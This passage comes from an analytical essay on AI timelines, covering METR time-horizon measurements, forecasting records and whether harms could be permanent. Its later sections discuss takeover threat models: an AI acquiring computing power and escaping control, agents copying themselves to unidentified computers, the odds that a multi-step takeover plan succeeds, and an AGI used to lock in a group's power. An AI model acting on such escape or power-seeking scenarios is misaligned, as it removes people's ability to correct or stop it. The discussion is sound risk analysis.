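Their paper also makes a better argument, which these results don't refute. It treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that, since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, has taught models to reason at length before they answer. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that when several evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied, the product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the components level off, and stops growing soon after the last one does. On this view, extending METR's straight line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time.

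The fitted version of this model put the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls well below it. By then, both forecasts were already too low. Doubling every seven months from METR's first estimate for GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about seven hours in July 2026, less than half of what AI had apparently reached in May. Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth in November on tasks that a program can check. That is some evidence against the model, but an S-curve slows only gradually at first, so 2027 will be a fairer test.

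Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. That fits the idea of a new technology taking over from an old one. Epoch AI also warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond fields such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The choice of curve matters a lot for the dates. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. They gave these dates for a one-month horizon at 50% success:

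| Assumed growth | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law (estimated to be faster than exponential) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | – |

The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data had almost no effect on the estimated date, so any prediction of a singularity from this chart rests on something other than the data.

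There must be a ceiling somewhere, and the arrival premise depends on how high it is. A ceiling of 100 hours would stop AI short of month-long tasks, while with a ceiling of 10,000 hours, AI would be completing year-long tasks well before it reached the limit. Neither would show up in today's data, so someone who expects the curve to flatten early needs a reason from outside the chart, such as a shortage of money or electricity.

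### How wrong could the measurements be?

METR openly acknowledges that its measurements are rough. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

Much of the noise comes from the estimates of how long tasks take humans. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that where it had to guess the length, 80% of its guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are probably rated that way partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's attempt to correct for this lowers these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

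The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. A handful of machine learning problems account for most of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the drop probably shows only how much a few tasks can change the result.

The logistic curve can also give strange results. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length, and removing them made it steeper. Similarly, an AI that gets better at very long tasks may end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explained in a January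 note on the limits of its method.

All this sounds worse for the forecast than it is. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $c$, then every horizon is wrong by that factor as well, and

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

A systematic error in the horizons moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope, which gives the doubling time. Such an error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the doubling time hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 even though the horizons themselves were uncertain. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

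An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse. Suppose that AI's measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the horizon has risen only to 8 hours, and each doubling took a third longer than it seemed. If METR instead gave the long tasks to unusually quick people, the true horizon might be 32 hours, and each doubling took a fifth less time than it seemed. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle whether stronger people got the harder tasks.

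METR may also underestimate AI, because it normally averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. Since people also fail more often on long tasks, AI can beat them even at lengths where it usually fails. On this measure the horizon has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the result depends on how hard the people tried. Someone who can abandon a long task and move on to the next may fail more often than an employee who has to finish it.

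### What happens when AI does real work

A more basic complaint is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that many of them are very unrealistic, and that METR's own paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. One is that a program scores every task, whereas real work can rarely be judged that way and takes time to check. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

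METR ran an early test of AI in real work in the first half of 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to two hours. AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% *slower*. METR began a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts its results. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not accurately measure working time for people who ran several agents at once. The 20% slowdown is therefore an old result that METR has not reliably replicated.

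OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 contains much better data on current models. The company estimated how often its agents finished the research tasks that its staff gave them, without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long each task would take a person:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
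|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

Part of the improvement may not come from better models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise without any change in the agents. If they started handing over harder jobs as the agents improved, the figures would understate the progress, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

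An agent that fails on more than half of its tasks can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas the report examined, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

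The figures also allow a rough estimate of AI's time horizon on real work. The estimate assumes that tasks in the 2-to-4-hour group take 2.8 hours and those in the 4-to-8-hour group take 5.7, and it fits a logistic curve like METR's to the two success rates.

| Rough horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

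The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. But the horizon itself is far shorter than METR's, which had apparently reached 16 hours by May. The 80% horizon barely changed. It is also much less reliable, because calculating it requires extrapolating from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take 15 minutes.

### Are the charts wrong by a factor of 33?

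The writer Ramez Naam thinks data like these discredit the best-known forecasts. He compares two estimates of the 80% horizon. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizon METR would be expected to find. The other is based on real work inside the companies, drawn from OpenAI's November report and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam's larger ratios, 133 and 177, compare the companies' figures with the 26.7-hour converted horizon of the best model from any developer. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the rough estimate of 16 minutes above, so it looks like a reasonable reading of the company's data. The ratios of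 33 and 41 are fairer, because a company's staff can't use a rival's unreleased model.

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is even less accurate, with horizons more than 110 times as long as those inside either company. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening.

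One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI might be the wrong index for this purpose. This is a weakness because ECI scores have risen fairly steadily while horizons have grown exponentially, so a small error in the score becomes a larger one in the horizon converted from it. METR can't check the result, since its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. But the conversion would have to be badly wrong to produce a 33-fold gap.

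Critics also say that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain much of the 133-fold gap, where the best model may belong to a rival, but not the ratios that compare the same models. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, which Naam criticises. The Rundown AI reports that, on Anthropic's own index, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. An agent could lead a lot of work in that sense and still need help with most of it.

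The most interesting objection is that some tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of all requests were like that, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time. This would also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew while its 50% horizon did. If a fixed share of OpenAI's October tasks were impossible, and that share were 15%, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 34 minutes, compared with 16 for all the tasks. If the share were 30%, it would be about 77 minutes, which still closes only part of the gap.

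Two other differences between the measures probably matter. OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in, so an agent that needed one sentence of correction fails even if it saved someone five hours. METR bases its human times on people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs and would finish sooner. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's testers a day.

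Some of the gap may also come from METR's 80% figures. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR doesn't account for this properly. With its adjustment, the best 80% horizon in early 2026 is roughly 6 minutes, about a tenth of the figure for a task of typical difficulty. In the comments, people who work with METR disagreed, saying that METR's curve already reflects this variation. One had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Since competent statisticians disagree this much about the same data, a ratio of two 80% horizons can't be very precise.

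The gap remains despite these points. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that result.

### Later dates, or a different forecast?

If AI's time horizon is much shorter on real work than on tests but grows just as fast, the forecast date moves a few years later. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 each amount to a little over five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the faster of METR's rates and three years at the slower. If the horizon on real work also grows more slowly, the delay could be far longer. The table projects forward from October 2026 to show when AI would complete year-long tasks of the kind OpenAI's researchers delegate.

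| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months (rough estimate from OpenAI's data) | late 2030 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 3.6 months (METR, recent) | late 2030 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 7 months (METR, long-run) | mid-2034 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 19 months (rough estimate from OpenAI's data) | about 2047 |

Only the last row puts the date more than twenty years away. It rests on a rise from 13 minutes to 16 over seven months, which a small change in how researchers chose their tasks could have produced by itself, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. But it does show that a critic of the arrival premise would have to establish that AI remains unreliable on ordinary work even as it manages increasingly long tasks some of the time.

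Unreliability would also hold back some dangers more than others. A hacker with many possible targets can accept failing on most of them, so a 50% horizon, or even a 20% one, is the relevant figure for that threat. A plan to take control permanently has many steps that all have to work. If it had twenty steps and an AI had an 80% chance of completing each one, the whole plan would succeed about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time. The 1% figure is too low because an AI could notice and repair some of its mistakes, but a failed step might also alert the people it was trying to evade.

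## What dates do forecasters give, and how good is their record?

Forecasters disagree about what the same charts imply, and in 2026 their dates for AI that can replace skilled people still ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. They were not all answering the same question, so a date means little without knowing which milestone it refers to and who gave it.

### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. In the group's update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before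 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. It surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

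On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, 2026). A very large survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023 asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 25% chance in the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

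| Who gave the forecast | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
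| Forecasting Research Institute panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. AI could take over AI research while still being poor at other professions. Metaculus must resolve its questions by checkable criteria, which Sarma and colleagues think makes the target narrower and the forecast dates earlier. The panel's definition pushes dates later, because the system must be on sale at a limited price and most panelists must agree that it qualifies.

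The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for automating every task was 2047, but their median for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers also gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but about a 25% chance that it could do everything by around the same date. These answers look more like quick reactions than considered forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which would give a date between the two.

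But differences between milestones can't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues count all white-collar work as automated only when AI beats the top human experts at virtually every task, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. They still give this at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's median expert doesn't reach 25% for the easier milestone until 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The wait for a reasonably priced product might account for a few years of that difference, but the rest is disagreement about AI itself.

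Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust a trend over a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before. Lifland and colleagues mostly extend trends. Their date for a superhuman researcher is July or September 2027 if they extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research, and mid-2028 if they extend staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work. Someone who starts from base rates would point out that no technology has ever replaced nearly all skilled work, and that American manufacturing took two to four decades to see sector-wide productivity gains from electricity.

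The panel's experts seem to discount the trend heavily. In spring 2026, their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. On 8 May, METR put the best model at 3 hours 6 minutes, 1.4 doublings short of that. Even at one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

Experts also disagree about whether today's methods are enough to reach human-level AI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that language models can't get there because they have no model of the world and can't plan. Even so, he wrote in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he said it could take much longer.

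Who chooses to answer also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Researchers at large had put that milestone at 2047. The organisers had recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, whose readers are probably more likely than most people to think AI is moving fast. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are similarly self-selected, since someone who expects AGI in 2090 is less likely to make a career of forecasting it.

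### Forecasts that were too slow

Since early 2025, AI has mostly advanced faster than people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

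The biggest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar reward each. OpenAI published an AI system's proposed solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had come closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who expected faster AI progress than most of the others, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

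In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By 5 March, Cotra thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No formal test has shown the original forecast to be wrong, though, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

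The panel's forecast of the 80% horizon is easier to score. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR's 8 May figure was already close to both forecasts while the survey was still open.

The 421 people who forecast 2025 did rather well on the benchmarks, but they badly underestimated how much money AI would make.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
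|---|---|---|
| Score on fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on professional hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Score on extremely hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. (Companies sometimes raise such ratings as a precaution, so this is weaker evidence than a test score.)

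People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think the scores are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. We therefore can't tell whose date for human-level AI to believe from how well they predict the next year's scores.

The AI Futures Project's model also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a factor of 1.7 from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The evidence that the model was too slow is only as reliable as that finding. At the low end of METR's range, if AI still caused 80% of the speed-up, it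 would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that matched the figure of 1.7, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. That step is risky because when a model gives a probability under 4% to what happened, either something unlikely occurred or the model may be wrong, and discarding the runs that don't match won't fix a wrong model. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

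### Forecasts that came too early

At first, *AI 2027* looked too fast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on a software benchmark by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late, although its revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2027*, so it was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on how they are averaged. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power.

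At 65% of the scenario's pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was then 21 to 33 months away. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Later estimates replaced that grade. By October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70–90%, and in November Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the *AI 2027* models and expected slower progress. FutureSearch says three of the scenario's authors moved towards its view during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates earlier again in early 2026.

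Some of these changes come from new data and some from changes of judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain why Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for such coding from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

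Public figures have made bolder predictions and missed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September of that year, and only one had come true. It predicted that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site looks for the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Its verdict on agents is debatable, since one company's coding agent was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million by September 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. The radiologist forecast was for 2021, so it has missed by far more than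 that.

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), marks some of the essay's other claims wrong and finds AI revenue well below the figure of about $100 billion a year that the essay sketched, but leaves the 2027 claim open.

Predictions of human-level AI have been failing for much longer. In 1965 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. The 2023 survey and the 2026 panel fit this pattern, each with a median 24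 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave even odds that, by 2040–2050, AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Experts' central date has stayed near the middle of the century for over a decade, although the more recent surveys ask about more capable machines.

This long record is biased, however, because a forecast of human-level AI by 2060, for example, can't prove too late until such AI exists. Every long-range forecast that has failed so far, such as one of human-level AI by 1985, must therefore have been too early. Short-range forecasts don't have this problem, because a benchmark score can come in above or below the prediction, and the recent errors have mostly underestimated progress.

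### What each method can and cannot show

No method has a track record on AGI itself, because AGI happens only once and most forecasters agree that it hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues compare what the methods are good for. (Language models drafted most of their review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | How opinion in the field is spread, and how it shifts | Whether the experts are right |
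| Forecasting platforms and markets | How people with good short-term records react to news | When broader kinds of AGI will arrive, since the question needs checkable criteria |
| Models of computing power | Which date follows from stated assumptions | Whether enough computing power produces AGI |
| Extending measured trends | Where a regular pattern leads if it continues | Breakthroughs, plateaus, or how test scores relate to general intelligence |
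| Company investment | What companies believe strongly enough to pay for | Whether they are right, or merely afraid of falling behind a rival |

The best-known model of computing power is Cotra's *Biological Anchors* of 2020. It starts from estimates of how much computation a human brain does, and projects when developers will have enough computing power to match it. The result was a median of around 2050, and later analyses with updated trends give around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and how much that matters depends on how fast computing power grows. If an estimate is too high by a factor of $k$, and computing power grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the forecast is late by

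$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a forecaster who overestimates the computing power needed for powerful AI by a factor of a thousand will predict a date only about four years too late. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the same error would make the predicted date about twenty years too late.

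Sarma and colleagues consider particular dates a weak signal, but the general shift towards earlier dates a strong one, because it appears across surveys, forecasting platforms and models. They call these methods independent, which seems too generous, since Metaculus users, survey respondents and modellers all react to the same releases and often to the same METR chart. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters share social networks and may make the same mistakes.

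### If the later dates are right

Suppose that the panel is right and the AI Futures Project is wrong. The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the 20% chance that it doesn't has to go back in. For experts, the chance of AGI by 2039 is then roughly

$$0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

The experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the superforecasters' imply 40% by 2047, just over twenty years from now. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what the typical panelist believes. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2039 and 2050 gives about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2046.

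The arrival premise holds that dangerous systems *may* exist within a decade or two, and a 33–40% chance is easily enough to support that. The case for ten years is weaker, because the experts' estimate for 2036 would be below 20%. Anyone who says that AGI will *probably* arrive within twenty years needs evidence that the panel didn't find convincing.

Even these figures may be too low for dangerous systems. The panel counts AGI only once it is on sale, but a system that could escape human control might exist inside a company well before that. AI also doesn't need to be AGI to hack or to help with biological weapons. The panel also expects AI to matter a great deal without AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, compared with 20% for AGI. The panel answered before OpenAI published that proposed solution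 to a Millennium Prize problem and before METR reported on Anthropic, so its next forecasts may give earlier dates.

The later dates weaken the case for acting immediately. Early work is justified only if the chance of arrival, multiplied by the other factors, is large enough. Lowering that chance from 90% to 30% cuts the expected benefit of the work to a third. If powerful AI arrives later, work started later could also prevent more of the same harm, so starting now adds less. Measures that take little effort, such as reporting rules, could still easily be justified. A halt to development, which Lifland and colleagues want because they expect a superhuman researcher in 2027, is much harder to justify if the date is 2047.

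## How could an event in the next twenty years have effects that last for generations?

Whenever powerful AI arrives, the argument also depends on its persistence premise, that some outcomes would be impossible to undo. Severe harm isn't always permanent. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, yet within twenty years most of the countries it had ruined were richer than before it began. An effect is irreversible only if nobody is left to reverse it or the people who are left have lost the power to do so.

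Human extinction would leave no later generations. In the other outcomes researchers describe, people survive but lose power. They might lose it to AI systems that escape their control, to a regime that uses AI to entrench itself, or gradually to institutions that no longer depend on them.

### Extinction

Extinction would be permanent, so the hard part is explaining how it could happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps. AI, or someone using it, starts a dangerous process. The process causes harm that spreads very widely, and nobody manages to stop it. This leads to a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and every attempt to preserve or rebuild human life then fails.

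Each step in the chain needs its own evidence. The trials of AI's help with biology, for example, provide evidence only about the beginning. Preventing any essential step would prevent extinction by that route, though other routes may remain.

The last step, from catastrophe to extinction, looks like the hardest. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some could adapt to a great deal. A disease that killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago. That would be by far the worst event in history, but it wouldn't be extinction. An AI system that treated people as an obstacle might also search for the survivors, which a disease can't do.

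Human extinction might not permanently end civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would build a civilisation. If none did, he guesses there would be about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the probability that nobody replaces humans is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. These guesses cover hundreds of millions of years, so they don't change whether the effects of extinction would last for generations.

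### Permanent loss of human control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the standard account, in which a system far more capable than people has a goal that conflicts with theirs. Computing power helps with almost any goal, so the system acquires more of it, even if it doesn't hate anyone. That makes it more capable and helps it acquire still more, and each round leaves people less able to intervene. Predators eventually run short of prey, but the system in this account faces no comparable limit. Sienicki and Sienicki add that not every capable AI would necessarily behave this way.

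If people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might not get it back, because software doesn't age and can run in many places at once. They would also be trying to regain control from a weaker position than the one they were in when they lost it.

The weakest part of the account is the assumption that nothing limits the system. AI runs on chips and electricity, and for now people make the chips and maintain the power stations. A system that disempowered people before robots could do that work would soon stop running. Companies could also use other AI systems to monitor for dangerous behavior, as long as those systems didn't take part in it.

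People can still recover control at an early stage, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had copied themselves to computers that nobody could identify, cutting them off would have been much harder. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that an off switch would be enough, because a system may run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may not notice the danger in time.

### Lock-in by whoever controls advanced AI

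Some choices last because changing them would cost too much. Social scientists call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier decisions limit what people can do later. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in favour of one gauge in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. More than half of the world's track still uses it. Nobody has to enforce the choice, since a country that wanted a different gauge would have to replace its track and trains together.

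*Lock-in* is path dependence strong enough to make a state of affairs very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's website, defines a feature of society as locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Society can still change after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, that country's government might change many times, but its victory could still have settled a good deal about the long run.

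A group could also create lock-in deliberately. MacAskill summarises how, starting from a country, company or alliance that has unrivalled military power and a constitution it wants to keep:

1. The group trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
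3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. A single country could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could use it to bind themselves to a treaty.

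This kind of lock-in requires AI that reliably pursues the goal its owners chose, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Better techniques for controlling AI would make AI systems less likely to escape human control, but would also make lock-in more feasible.

Even a perfectly loyal AGI might not know what to do in a world its makers hadn't imagined. If we could consult James Madison today, he would have firm views on the powers of the Senate, but perhaps none on whether a person who copies their own mind should get two votes. Outsiders might also overthrow the group, or its leaders might change their minds. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely than most to reconsider, because nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments.

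### Don't most effects fade?

History gives good reason to doubt that any regime lasts. The Qing, Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires were major powers in 1900, and all four had collapsed by the end of 1922. Technologies get replaced too. Critics of attempts to shape the distant future say that the effects of present events *wash out*, because later wars, inventions and decisions alter them until the starting point hardly matters. They often make an exception for extinction.

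A simple model shows how strong this objection is. If a regime has a constant chance $h$ of falling each year, its chance of surviving for $t$ years is

$$(1-h)^t$$

If its risk of falling is 1% a year, the regime has a 37% chance of surviving for a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. Any constant risk would eventually end it. The objection is therefore much stronger against MacAskill, who is looking for effects that last for a good part of civilisation's future, than against the persistence premise, which requires effects to last only for generations. But the size of the risk matters, because at 5% a year fewer than one regime in a hundred would last even a century.

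MacAskill replies that the risk need not stay constant, because advanced AI could remove many of the usual causes of change.

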